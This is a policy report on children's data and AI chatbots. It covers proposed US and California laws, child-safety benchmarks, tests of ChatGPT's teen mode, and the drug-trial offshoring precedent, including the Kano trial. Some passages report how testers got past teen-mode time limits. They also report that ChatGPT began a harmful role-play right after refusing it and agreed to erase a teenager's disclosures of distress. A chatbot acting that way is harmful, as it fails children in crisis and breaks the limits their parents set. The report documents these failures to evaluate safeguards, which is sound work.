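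A single privacy rule for all ages would end the difference in how minors' and adults' data are treated, but pretraining text and paid annotators' judgements would still reflect adults more than minors. If a law banned training on live conversations and ratings from users of any age, developers would rely more on annotators, who are almost all adults.

In the sky example, removing the children whom the company recognised raised the pooled preference for the detailed answer from 70% to 77%. If the company could use only data from paid adults, the figure would be 80%. Equal protection could therefore tilt the model slightly further towards adults than a rule for minors alone. Developers combine several sources of data, so the real effect would be smaller. A rule that allowed training with consent would have a different effect, depending on who agreed.

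A company that didn't check ages also couldn't tell which ratings came from children. It could instead recruit children for separate studies, with their parents' permission, and ask their ages. This would cost more than using chat logs but would involve far fewer people.

A law for all ages may still treat children differently. The GDPR covers everyone, but the extra weight it gives to children's interests gave Meta a reason to exclude minors' public posts from training while using adults'. To remove the difference, a law would have to set the same limits for both groups, and many people would object to giving children no extra protection.

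### The case for special rules

Supporters of special rules reply that children are more vulnerable than adults. Straight Arrow's *The privacy paradox* reports Senator Markey's view that minors are especially vulnerable to AI systems, and describes a November 2025 investigation by Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine, which found that chatbots responded well to direct statements such as "I want to die" but consistently failed when a teenager's distress was subtler or emerged over time. This is a good reason for chatbots to take special care with teenagers, but a weaker reason to keep teenagers' conversations out of training, because a developer might need such conversations to fix the problem.

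Supporters also dispute that S. 4199 would lead to age checks for everyone, since the bill doesn't require them. Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, told Straight Arrow that it prefers this approach because federal courts have struck down similar laws with mandatory age gates. But EFF argues that the bill would still give companies a reason to check, because they could face liability for failing to recognise a child. Other critics fear that companies will instead claim not to know users' ages. Both could happen at different companies.

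The timing of OpenAI's age-prediction system weakens EFF's argument somewhat. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced the rollout in January, two months before Markey introduced the bill. Large companies apparently have other reasons to estimate ages, including teenagers' safety, and a limit on training may add little to the data they already collect to do so. The limit could matter more to a small company that has no age checks.

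The political objection to EFF's proposal is that a rule for everyone may never pass. Congress passed COPPA in 1998, but in August 2026 EFF was still asking it for a comprehensive privacy law. Companies would also have more reason to oppose limits on adults' data, which would cost them much more than limits on children's data. EPIC supports S. 4199 and also promotes its own model law, the People-First Chatbot Bill, which has many similar protections. For a group that wants both, backing the children's bill first makes sense unless passing it would make Congress less willing to protect adults.

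## Do adult models with added restrictions serve children well?

A company that knows a user is a minor can turn the minor away, train a separate model for children, or offer a wrapped adult model. The large companies seem not to have trained separate models. A wrapped adult model is trained mostly on adults' data and judgements, with instructions, filters and limits added for minors. Published tests suggest that wrapping blocks much of the most harmful content but does less to make answers easy to understand or to help a model detect that a child is in trouble.

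### What companies offer minors

Anthropic has limited its Claude app to adults since its launch. Character.AI, whose users chat with fictional characters, let teenagers have open-ended chats until November 2025. California's SB 1119 will make barring minors more attractive. Under the text on GovBuddy, an operator that bars them must still establish users' ages and publish how it does so, but it is exempt from most of the law's other duties, including those to assess risks to children, limit their time and undergo audits.

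Google and OpenAI let minors use their AI models. According to Samaa TV, a 2025 assessment by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that Gemini's under-13 and teen versions were largely identical to the adult version apart from light filters. Google may have changed these versions since.

OpenAI's version is better documented. It launched in August 2026, and Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes it as a collection of settings, prompts, filters and interface features, not a separate model. ChatGPT is also the chatbot young people mention most. In a survey the assessment cites, 40% of 9- to 17-year-olds named it, although its minimum age is 13.

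Suppose a 14-year-old asks ChatGPT for a strict diet. If she gave her real age at sign-up, or the age-prediction system flagged her account, she is already using the teen version. The company can tell the model that she is a teenager through a system prompt, text added before the conversation. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, can screen her question and the model's answer. If she has linked her account to a parent's, the parent may get an alert about an eating disorder. The parent can also set Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, and Study Hours, when new chats start in a mode that gives hints instead of answers. From July 2027, SB 1119 will add a default limit of one hour per session.

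OpenAI's rules for what its models should tell teenagers are in the Model Spec, its public description of how the models should behave. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added Under-18 Principles, under which the model should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encourage offline relationships, and treat teenagers neither as adults nor with condescension. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced stricter wording, under which ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. A company can put such rules in the system prompt or train the model to follow them whenever it learns that the user is a teenager, and neither method requires data from teenagers.

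OpenAI reorganised the whole Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in practice. OpenAI evidently still treats teenagers separately, since it said on 30 October that it would narrow ChatGPT's answers to them about weapons and security systems, even in chats that seem harmless (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards*, 2026).

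Researchers have trained small models for children, though not necessarily on children's data. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* introduces KIDLlama alongside the KIDBench test described earlier. Its makers gave existing models questions that a child might ask, had another model criticise the answers, revised them and trained KIDLlama on the results. Adults wrote the questions, so KIDLlama reflects ideas of what children need that came from adults and other models.

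### Who writes the tests

Most tests of how chatbots treat children date from 2025 and 2026, and the early ones concentrated on refusals. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) based its list of risks on how pupils used and misused a chatbot in a middle school, then used hand-written prompts to test whether six models refused unsafe or inappropriate requests. The results varied substantially. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) tested eight families of models on scenarios for ages 7 to 12 and 13 to 17, and reported critical safety deficiencies.

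A refusal score is a poor measure of whether a model is fit for children, because a model that refused everything would do very well. KIDBench asks for more. Its judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as safety, suitability for ages 7 to 11, emotional support and whether the answer sets sensible limits. The test has 500 basic questions, 50 in each of ten categories, and its makers put each question to 13 models in three ways:

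- with no sign that a child was asking
- with wording that implied a child, such as a mention of a school friend's drawing
- with an instruction that the user was aged 7 to 11

With no sign of a child, the models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31. Implied cues raised scores by 0.89 points on average, and the explicit instruction raised them by 1.67. With that instruction, every model scored above 3.8, and the best scored 4.98.

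The low scores in the first condition are partly an artefact of the test. The judge marked 88% of those answers as a poor match for a child's stage of development, but the models had no indication that they were talking to a child, so it was reasonable to answer as they would an adult. Still, real children often ask questions without mentioning their age, and the condition shows what answers they would get when the company fails to recognise them as children.

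No child wrote KIDBench's questions or judged the answers. The questions were based on posts in which parents, teachers and childcare workers described what children ask, and a child psychologist and a second reviewer with psychology training checked the material. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did the main scoring. Other benchmarks, such as SproutBench and KORA, use simulated children. MinorBench has the closest link to real children, because pupils' behaviour shaped its list of risks, but adults wrote its prompts.

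Adults can judge some chatbot answers to children more reliably than others. An adult can tell that a chatbot has given a child instructions for buying drugs. But an adult or a model is less able to judge whether a nine-year-old would understand an explanation of infection, and could easily assume the text is clear because it looks simple.

### ChatGPT before and after teen mode

Common Sense Media ran the most informative test of an adult model with added restrictions. Its testers posed as teenagers and sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens and half after. After the launch, they repeated many of the earlier prompts on accounts with the same stated ages. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis hotline, a professional or another medical resource.

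The table gives the results on those 201 prompts for accounts with a stated age of 13.

| Share of answers that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any of the resources | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The changes were larger within individual topics than in the totals. The share of answers that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression and rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, although the psychiatrists thought none of them needed one. Teenagers who often get unnecessary referrals may learn to skip over them.

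The answers became about half as long but harder to read. On the same mental-health prompts, the average reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to nearly tenth, and 17% of answers were at eleventh-grade level or above, up from 5%. The formula measures only the length of sentences and words, so it can't show whether any teenager failed to understand. But some of the vocabulary was difficult, such as "phantosmia" in an answer to a tester who described a smell that wasn't there.

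ChatGPT also asked far fewer questions after the launch. Before it, virtually every answer to a prompt that called for a crisis resource contained a question, often about whether the teenager was dizzy or had taken anything. Afterwards only 13% did. This is probably a real loss, because a doctor would normally ask such questions before deciding how urgent the problem was.

The comparison can't show that teen mode caused these changes, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September. Common Sense Media also campaigns for tighter rules, and it didn't measure how closely its testers agreed with one another. Its rating of ChatGPT as an "unacceptable risk" for minors reflects its own demanding threshold, which requires a crisis referral in 95% of the cases that need one. The figures are more useful than the rating because they show that adding a layer for teenagers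 did not reliably produce answers that suited them better.

The parental alerts did badly in a separate test. The testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parents' accounts, then talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. None of the parents' accounts received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer. The testers did receive four alerts from accounts on which they had discussed these subjects for weeks.

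Other limits were easy to get round. A teenager could leave Study Hours by deleting a short prefix from the message box, and escape Quiet Hours by changing the device's time zone. OpenAI reports promising early gains in student performance from tools like Study mode, and the testers found that Study mode worked when a teenager chose to use it. But a tired teenager can leave it off, and with it off, ChatGPT completed all 80 homework assignments that the testers gave it, usually after suggesting Study mode first.

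### Harmful content and poor fit

ChatGPT did best on requests that are easy to recognise as harmful. It refused explicit sexual roleplay and generally didn't supply methods of self-harm or plans for severe dieting. Filters work well on such requests because the problem is usually clear from the wording.

The added restrictions work less well when the words look innocent. ChatGPT turned down "I want to kiss you", but when a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered in the role of a partner. It also said it wouldn't act out a scene in which someone threatens herself with a gun, then began the scene in the next sentence.

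Failures to recognize distress are even harder to catch. One tester described three days without sleep and hearing voices, then told ChatGPT to forget it all because it was a joke. ChatGPT agreed and said it had removed the disclosures from memory, though it also suggested talking to an adult. A filter for dangerous content would not flag that reply. The Common Sense Media (2025) investigation described earlier found similar failures in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI.

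Simple safety rules can also fail the children who most need help. Telling a parent is usually good advice, but it could be dangerous for a child whose parent is causing the harm. KIDBench examined 65 answers to questions in which a parent or relative might be causing harm. About a quarter recommended turning to a parent or relative without qualification, and only 31% explicitly suggested an adult outside the situation. ChatGPT increasingly mentions a trusted adult, which is welcome only if it can make an exception for cases like these.

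Vocabulary is the easiest thing to adapt for children. A company could measure the reading level of each answer and have the model rewrite any that were too hard, without using any data from children. Reasoning is harder to adapt, because a child can know every word in an explanation of fractions and still miss a step that an adult takes for granted. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, point out a different weakness in one of OpenAI's own examples, an interactive picture of the ideal gas law. Moving its sliders didn't change the other quantities as the law requires, and a student who didn't already know the law could easily miss the error.

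OpenAI's published tests cover how its models handle sensitive content better than how well they explain things to children. The company has begun to report how its models perform against standards for under-18s in areas such as self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. A model could pass all of these tests and still explain fractions badly to a 13-year-old.

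Stricter filters also make some harmless answers less useful. If OpenAI limits answers about weapons even in harmless chats, a 15-year-old writing about medieval sieges may get a less detailed answer than an adult would. That may be justified if the limit prevents violence, but a test that counts only harmful answers would not measure the loss of useful detail.

### Can a model adapt from instructions alone?

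The best argument for adding restrictions to an adult model is that a capable model has already been trained on a great deal of writing for and about children, including children's books, school textbooks, parents' forums and research on child development. Telling it that the user is nine may be enough for it to adjust its answers, much as a good doctor who normally treats adults can speak differently to a child. If so, training on children's conversations would add privacy risks for little gain.

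KIDBench supports this argument. A one-sentence instruction raised every model's score, and several came close to full marks. ChatGPT also picked up age from conversation in Common Sense Media's tests. On accounts registered to 19-year-olds, testers spent a week talking about middle school, locker combinations and starting puberty, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but the account never switched to the teen version.

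Near-perfect scores from a model judge are weaker evidence than they look. The answering model and the judge both learned about children mostly from adults' writing. If both learned the same mistake about how nine-year-olds think, the answer will contain the mistake and the judge will still score it highly. Only a test with nine-year-olds could reveal the mistake. The judge also gave its second-highest marks to a group of models that included one from its own family, which may reflect a bias.

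Other results are less favourable. In the study by Misra and colleagues described earlier, models told that a user was a teenager still often recommended unsuitable films. In Common Sense Media's tests, accounts with stated ages of 13 and 17 got answers that the testers couldn't tell apart in language, complexity or subject matter. This is evidence against OpenAI's product more than against wrapping itself, since OpenAI could presumably give the model the user's exact age and tell it to take that into account. But it shows that a company can know a user's age and make little use of it.

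Speech recognition offers a cleaner test of what children's data can add, because a transcript is either right or wrong. Programs trained mostly on adult speech tend to make more errors with young children, whose voices are higher and whose pronunciation is less regular. In 2023 Attia and colleagues further trained Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on recordings of American schoolchildren talking with a virtual science tutor. When they tested the small version on recordings from the same collection that they had left out of the training, its error rate had fallen by about a third, from 13.93% of words to 9.11%. Some of the gain may have come from adapting to the collection's sound quality and subject matter. Even so, the improvement shows why Amazon valued children's Alexa recordings.

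Chatbots may not gain as much from children's data as speech recognisers, because instructions can change how a language model writes but can't improve a recogniser's hearing. A language model can use shorter sentences when asked, for example, since it has seen plenty of them. Children's data would probably add most where adults' writing is a poor guide, such as in the ways children misunderstand fractions or hint at trouble at home.

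*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* cites KidLM, a 2024 project by Nayeem and Rafiei to build language models around children's linguistic, cognitive and safety needs. They trained an existing model further on writing for children, some of it by children. The resulting model fills in missing words and doesn't hold conversations, so its results are little evidence of whether a modern chatbot would need such training.

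### How limits on memory narrow this route

A model that adapts to a user through context needs information about that user. If a 12-year-old has shown over several weeks that she mixes up numerators and denominators, a chatbot that remembers this can help her without anyone training a model on her conversations. OpenAI's revised Model Spec relies more on this kind of information, with a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what a person wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

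SB 1119 will require chatbots to keep what it calls persistent conversational memory, the use of earlier conversations in later ones, off by default. Only a parent can turn it on, and only through an account linked to the child's, so a teenager whose parents never set up an account can't have it. The law makes exceptions for information that the chatbot needs to keep the child safe or to apply the user's preferences, including educational settings. A chatbot could probably save a child's preference for short explanations, but it is less clear that a record of her mistakes with fractions would count as a preference.

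The rules are looser for 16- and 17-year-olds, who may reopen an old conversation as long as the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them. The law also appears to let a company turn memory on for them by default if it has effective controls against the risks, such as limits on recalling sensitive subjects.

The US Senate bill, S. 4199, would be stricter. It would let a company use a known minor's personal data to shape an answer only if the company collected the data in the current session. A session ends 12 hours after the minor's last message or three days after it began, whichever comes first. If a child does homework with a chatbot from four to five each afternoon, 23 hours pass between sessions, so the company could not use data from previous days to shape its answers. Parents could choose longer periods, perhaps subject to the 30-day cap mentioned earlier.

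Read literally, the clause could even stop a company from using the age a child gave at sign-up to decide how to answer them months later, which would be odd for a bill meant to protect minors. The company could try to avoid this by having the phone send an age signal at the start of each session. It could also rely on the bill's permission to use minors' data to address risks of harm, though that permission appears in the section on training. The permission might justify a safer answer about dieting, but probably not a simpler explanation of fractions.

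The memory limits have a serious purpose. According to the bill's findings, long conversations weaken a chatbot's safeguards, and KIDBench's simulated conversations partly support this. In the worst cases, answer quality fell by almost a point on the five-point scale as the conversation went on. A chatbot with a long memory could also become more persuasive, or encourage a lonely child to treat it as a friend. But ChatGPT's parental alerts seemed to depend on weeks of history. SB 1119 clearly allows memory for safety, and S. 4199 probably allows some.

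Restrictions on both training and memory leave a company two ways to fit a model to children. It can rely on what the model has already learned, or it can study children separately. Together, the restrictions make separate study more important, although neither law requires it.

### What California will require companies to test

Under SB 1119, from July 2027, a company that admits minors must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. The company must test for each "covered harm" and describe its methods, including the public benchmarks and research it consulted. If it uses only public benchmarks, it must explain why. It must then take reasonable steps to reduce any risk it finds, and document those steps.

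The law covers foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination, so it doesn't cover a confusing answer about fractions. An answer that misses a teenager's distress could lead to physical or severe psychological harm, so a careful company should test for that as well as for dangerous content. But the law doesn't require children to take part in the testing, and a company could meet the duty by having adults write the prompts and a model score the answers.

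Independent audits begin by 2029, but companies with annual revenue under $500 million don't need one until 2032. Many smaller companion apps will therefore go years without anyone outside the company checking their assessments.

The law requires companies to involve children only in the test described earlier, of whether children and their parents can find and use the safety features. A company might learn from this test that 13-year-olds don't understand a break reminder. It wouldn't have to ask the same children whether they understood the chatbot's explanation of fractions, even though it would already have recruited them and obtained the necessary permissions. Requiring companies to test the chatbot's answers with children too would be a fairly small change to the law, and it would produce evidence that no current benchmark provides.

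### What would settle the question

No published test with real children compares an adult model with added restrictions to the same model after training on children's data. Such a study would need three versions of one capable model, all with the same filters and all receiving the child's age. The first would get no further training, the second would train on children's conversations collected with permission, and the third would train on an equal number of adults' conversations. The third is needed because any extra training might improve the model, regardless of whose conversations it used.

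The researchers could then randomly assign each child to one version, have that version explain something new, and give the child a short quiz. Suppose 60% of children answer a key question correctly after using the wrapped model and 70% after using the one trained on children's data. With about 360 children in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The experiment would need fewer than 1,100 children, plus those who supplied the training conversations.

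Researchers could test how well the three versions recognize distress by having clinicians judge their answers to real messages that families had agreed to share, without knowing which version wrote each answer. Sending children in crisis to a chatbot that might fail them would be unethical. Results should be reported separately for each age group, since a wrapper might serve 16-year-olds well and 8-year-olds badly.

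If the adult model with added restrictions did as well as the one trained on children's data, the case for collecting children's conversations would be much weaker. If it did clearly worse, lawmakers could use the size of the gap to estimate roughly how much children lose under a ban on training. A result in between seems most likely, with little difference in vocabulary and a larger one in diagnosing a child's mistakes, but this is a guess.

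### Why companies choose to wrap

Privacy law doesn't seem to explain the lack of models built for American teenagers. Common Sense Media reports that OpenAI trains on teenagers' conversations by default, without distinguishing them from adults'. Teenagers or their parents can opt out. COPPA covers only children under 13, and SB 1119's limits on data have not yet taken effect. OpenAI could therefore have used teenagers' conversations to build a model for them, but it chose to add restrictions to its general model instead.

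ChatGPT even asks teenagers for preference data. In the middle of a test conversation about four days without sleep and hearing voices, it asked the teen account which of two responses it preferred. The timing was bad, and a developer who pools such a choice with those of adults learns very little about teenagers, for the reasons given in the sky example. The teen version's reading level rises and it treats 13- and 17-year-olds identically, as one might expect if OpenAI has teenagers' data but doesn't use it to learn what they need. Outsiders can't confirm this because they don't know which conversations OpenAI trained on.

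Cost is a better explanation. A company with one model can improve it for everybody at once, while a second model would need its own training and safety tests with every release. Liability also gives companies a reason to restrict an adult model rather than build one for children. SB 1119 lets families sue when a child suffers actual harm because a company lacked a proper crisis protocol or failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, for example, encouragement of self-harm. It does not let them sue over a bad explanation of fractions. A company that wants to avoid lawsuits will therefore spend on filters or shut minors out altogether.

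Privacy law probably matters more for children under 13, because of COPPA's consent rules, and may also matter more in Europe. If Congress passes S. 4199, its training ban would preserve a choice that companies first made because of cost and liability.

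## Do strict rules move data collection to other countries?

If Congress passes S. 4199, chatbot companies will no longer be able to train freely on the conversations of Americans they know to be under 18. They might then look for young people's data in countries with looser rules. That would shift some of the privacy risk to children in those countries, and models would come to fit those children better than they would fit the American minors the law is meant to protect. Nobody has measured whether AI companies do this. The best-documented precedent is in medicine, where drug companies have tested products abroad for decades and critics have long accused them of doing so to escape regulation.

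### Where drug companies ran their trials

Congress offered drug companies six extra months of market protection in the United States for running trials in children, so that the FDA could label drugs properly for American children. In 2010 Sara Pasquali and colleagues at Duke University published the first study of where companies ran these trials, which Duke Health summarises in *Questions Abound as Pediatric Clinical Trials Move Overseas*. The researchers examined 174 trials published between 1998 and 2007, with sites in 54 countries. Most enrolled patients in at least one country outside the United States, more than a third included developing or transitioning countries, and 11% took place entirely abroad. About half the trials under the programme were never published, so the true shares could be different.

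Trials in adults had already shifted abroad too. Glickman and colleagues reported in 2009 that the 20 largest American drug companies were running a third of their trials only at foreign sites. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010) reports that 80% of the applications for drugs and biologics approved in the 2008 financial year contained foreign data, and that more than half of the people tested were outside the United States. But most of the foreign participants were in Western Europe, where trials are not loosely regulated. Much commentary on offshoring wrongly assumes that foreign trials are.

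The FDA inspected 1.9% of the American sites and 0.7% of the foreign ones. A company did not need the FDA's permission to start a trial wholly abroad, but if it later used the results to sell a drug in the United States, it had to show that it had followed international standards of good clinical practice. American law had some influence over foreign trials because it controlled access to the American market.

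Newer figures don't suggest that research on children has left rich countries. *The global landscape of pediatric monoclonal antibody (mAb) clinical trials* found 1,863 registered trials of antibody drugs that included children. The United States hosted 1,061 of them, Canada 203 and China 170. The counts come from an American registry, so they probably overstate the American share. *The Global Clinical Trial Landscape for Children and Adolescents With Cancer* drew on registries worldwide and found 3,149 cancer trials for children only, 81% of them with sponsors in high-income countries. Sponsors can run trials abroad, though, so this figure doesn't rule out offshoring.

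### The Kano trial

The case that most damaged the reputation of offshored research took place in Kano, northern Nigeria, during a 1996 meningitis epidemic. The American company Pfizer wanted to know whether children could take its new antibiotic, trovafloxacin (Trovan), by mouth, which would have been an advance in places with few nurses to give injections. Lee (2010) describes in *Informed consent* how Pfizer's team chose 200 sick children from those awaiting treatment. The team gave half of them Trovan and the other half ceftriaxone, an established antibiotic. Doctors Without Borders says in *Pfizer Falsely Claims MSF Involvement in the Company's Unethical 1996 Drug Trials* that its own team was treating children in the same hospital with an approved drug.

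Five children on Trovan died, as did six on ceftriaxone, and others were left blind, deaf or paralysed. Meningitis can cause all of this on its own, and Lee puts the risk of death at under 15% even with early treatment, so the deaths alone don't show that Trovan was harmful. The conduct of the trial is harder to defend. For children who were improving, staff cut the ceftriaxone dose to a third of the recommended amount because the injections hurt. Pfizer said the lower dose was still enough, but ceftriaxone's manufacturer said it could have made the drug less effective and skewed the comparison. The team also mostly abandoned the blood tests meant to show which children were not responding, because it didn't have enough staff.

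The main dispute was about consent. Pfizer's plan required staff to offer parents a document, or read it to them, in English or Hausa. Many parents later said they had not known their child was in an experiment. According to Lee, Pfizer could not produce evidence that staff had told parents the treatment was experimental, that they could refuse it, or that another organisation was offering standard treatment at the same site. The company called this a procedural error and said "verbal consent was obtained". A letter recording an ethics committee's approval turned out to be backdated.

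The families sued in the United States in 2001, under a statute that lets foreigners bring some claims over violations of international law. A trial court dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived it in January 2009. That July, Pfizer settled with Kano State for $75 million. When it announced the settlement, Pfizer denied any wrongdoing and said that the Nigerian government had approved the study and that parents or guardians had consented. Pharmafile's *Kano, Nigeria, drug trial* reports that Pfizer settled the remaining lawsuits in February 2011. By then, the 200-patient trial had led to more than 500 claims for compensation. The first four families received $175,000 each in August 2011. *Pfizer settles with victims of Nigerian drug trial* (Lenzer, 2011) reports that the families involved strongly criticised the settlement. The last payments came in 2014, according to Business &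 Human Rights Resource Centre's *Nigeria*, 18 years after the trial. The US Supreme Court has since made lawsuits of this kind much harder to bring.

The Kano trial is strong evidence of what can go wrong when a company experiments on children far from anyone who can hold it to account, but weaker evidence that strict American rules push research abroad. Pfizer needed hundreds of children with meningitis at once, and Kano had them. Pfizer also needed the FDA's authorisation to export the drug. American law did more for future American patients than for the children in the trial. According to the families' lawsuit, FDA inspectors later found inconsistencies in the Kano data, and Pfizer withdrew its application to use Trovan against epidemic meningitis.

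### Did regulation cause the move?

Drug companies have several reasons to test abroad that are unrelated to escaping rules. Staff and hospitals cost less. Recruitment is faster, and *Current globalization of drug interventional clinical trials* cites reports that companies finished late-stage trials up to six or seven months earlier in low-cost countries. Many patients there have never taken a similar drug, which makes the new drug's effect easier to detect. A company may also need results from a country to sell the drug there.

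Pasquali attributed the pattern her team found to lower costs and fewer regulatory requirements. "It's much cheaper, easier, and less time consuming" to do research abroad, she said. Her study counted locations and did not test causes, so this is an informed opinion rather than a finding. *The Changing Geography of Clinical Research*, by Haeussler and Rake, examined causes using trials registered between 2002 and 2012. Cost explained little of the growth outside the traditional countries, while the strength of local science explained more. Trials increased quickly in South Korea and China but only slightly in India, the country people most often named as the destination. This counts against the idea that companies simply go wherever research is cheapest. The study mainly compared costs, markets and knowledge, so it did not directly test the effect of regulation.

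India comes closest to such a test, because it loosened its rules and then tightened them. *Regulating clinical trials in India* (Porter, 2018) explains that before 2005, a company could test a foreign drug there only one phase behind the trials abroad, so a mid-stage trial in India, for example, had to wait until a late-stage trial elsewhere had finished. In 2005 India let companies run trials there and abroad at the same time, and it became a popular destination. But around then it also sped up approvals, abolished a tax on trials and strengthened drug patents, so it is unclear how much of the boom came from the change in research rules.

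The effect of tightening the rules is just as hard to determine. After reports of abuses and pressure from the Supreme Court, the Indian government announced stronger protections for trial participants in 2013, and Porter describes an "exodus" of trials. Citeline's *NIH confirms cut-back in Indian trials but large sponsors hope for reform* reports that the US National Institutes of Health, a public funder with no drugs to sell, said it had stopped Indian trials mainly because of the changing regulations. This is better evidence than most because the organisation that left gave its reason. Yet figures in The Hindu show that approvals had already fallen from 529 in 2010 to 283 in 2011 and 253 in 2012, so most of the decline came before the new rules and the lawsuit that led to them.

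The Indian episode still makes it likely that regulation moves some research, and uncertainty about coming rules may matter as much as their strictness. India later revised its rules to attract trials again. Porter doubts that countries will compete by removing protections until none are left, but thinks the fear of losing business can stop a government from adopting rules it wants. This evidence concerns the rules of the host country, whereas the claim about AI is that strict rules at home push companies abroad. The evidence from medical research for that claim is mostly the opinion of people in the field.

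### Three ways to use foreign children's data

An AI company could go abroad for children's data by collecting it from foreign children itself, buying a dataset that someone else made abroad, or moving the training to another country. The law treats these options quite differently.

An American company can't easily avoid COPPA by collecting children's data abroad itself. According to FTC guidance, the law covers US-based services that collect information from foreign children, as well as foreign services aimed at American children. An American firm that offers a maths tutor to ten-year-olds in Kenya therefore needs their parents' verifiable consent, as it would in the United States. The FTC has also enforced the law against foreign companies. VTech, a Hong Kong toymaker, paid $650,000 in 2018 to settle charges over children's data.

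The rules leave a much bigger gap for purchased datasets. COPPA applies to information that an operator collects online from a child. If a Kenyan company records pupils reading aloud in a classroom and sells the recordings to an American developer, the recording probably didn't happen online and the developer probably didn't collect it. But if the developer commissioned the recordings and the children used an app, the developer might count as an operator, because COPPA also covers those on whose behalf a service collects data. Similarly, neither S. 4199 nor SB 1119 seems to stop a company from buying recordings of children who have never used its chatbot.

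Article 3 of the GDPR, which sets out where the regulation applies, has a comparable limit. The regulation covers any company that processes data as part of its EU office's activities, even if the children and the computers are elsewhere, so a French company recording children in Senegal must comply. A company with no EU office is covered only when it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. If an American company recorded the same children without involving a European office, the GDPR would probably not apply, even if the company later sold the resulting model in France.

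Moving training abroad is the least effective way to avoid strict rules. A company that has collected conversations from children in Germany can't avoid the GDPR by sending those conversations to a data centre in another country, and the regulation adds conditions on the transfer. An operator's duties under COPPA also don't depend on where its servers are. But the GDPR can be hard to enforce against foreign companies. Several European regulators have fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company with no office in the EU, and have struggled to collect the fines.

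Lawmakers could close the gap for purchased data by regulating the product instead of how its data was collected, as drug law does. The EU already does this for copyright. Its AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and the Act's preamble says this applies wherever the model was trained. The Act has no equivalent requirement for children's data.

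### Are other countries more permissive?

A company looking for looser rules would have fewer countries to choose from than five years ago. The table summarizes the rules in six countries that people often mention as alternatives to Europe or the United States.

| Country | Age | Main limits | Room for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Under 18 | Verifiable parental consent; no tracking or behavioural monitoring of children | With consent; data that people have made public themselves; some research |
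| China | Under 14 for parental consent | The law treats children's data as sensitive; government assessment for large exports of it | With a parent's consent |
| Brazil | Under 12 for the special consent rule; under 18 for best interests | The child's best interests come first | With consent, or on another legal basis that serves the child's best interests |
| Australia | No fixed age; the regulator lets companies presume that people of 15 or over can consent | General privacy law, with a children's code due by 10 December 2026 | Depends partly on the code |
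| Japan | No age in the original law; guidance suggests parental consent up to about 12 to 15 | General privacy law | Fairly wide, but the regulator has planned changes |
| Singapore | Guidance suggests parental consent under 13 | General privacy law, with guidance on children | Consent, or exceptions for business improvement and research |

India now has some of the strictest rules on paper. Its 2023 data protection act requires verifiable parental consent for anyone under 18, and this duty applies from May 2027 under the timetable the government set in November 2025. COPPA covers only children under 13, so a company that moved a project using 15-year-olds' conversations from the United States to India would face stricter rules from then on.

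India's act exempts outsourcing firms from most of its duties, including those on children, when they handle foreigners' data under a contract with a foreign company. An American developer could therefore send American children's conversations to India for labelling without triggering the Indian consent rule, but COPPA would still apply to the developer.

In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, partly because of the risks to children. It lifted the order at the end of August after Meta agreed to changes, including leaving out under-18s' accounts while the authority completed its review. Brazilian law also covers any data collected in Brazil, wherever the company processes it. In 2025 Brazil passed another law to protect under-18s online.

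China restricts sending personal data abroad as well as collecting it. Since 2024, a company that sends sensitive data on more than 10,000 people abroad in a year has had to pass a government security assessment. All personal data on children under 14 counts as sensitive. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed requiring providers of human-like chatbots to get users' separate consent before training on their conversations.

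Japan and Singapore are known as permissive largely because their copyright laws let developers copy protected works to train models. Those laws don't govern the use of children's personal data. Singapore is still probably the least strict of the six, because a company that already holds personal data can sometimes use it to improve its products without new consent. In January 2026, Japan's regulator set out plans to require parental consent for children under 16, but also to let companies share data without consent to produce statistics, a category that would include some AI development.

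Enforcement may matter more than the text of a law. Nigeria has required parental consent for processing children's data since 2023, so a company that ran something like the Kano project to collect recordings instead of testing drugs would be breaking Nigerian law, but it might not be caught. Some newer regulators do enforce their rules. In 2023, Kenya's regulator fined a school for publishing pupils' pictures without their parents' consent. A company determined to avoid the rules would probably now be most attracted to countries with few inspectors, whatever their laws require.

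### Where children's datasets come from

There seems to be no publicly documented case of an AI company moving the collection of children's data abroad because of a privacy law. The claim that strict rules push collection to other countries is a prediction, supported by a loose analogy with medicine and by the gap in the rules for purchased datasets.

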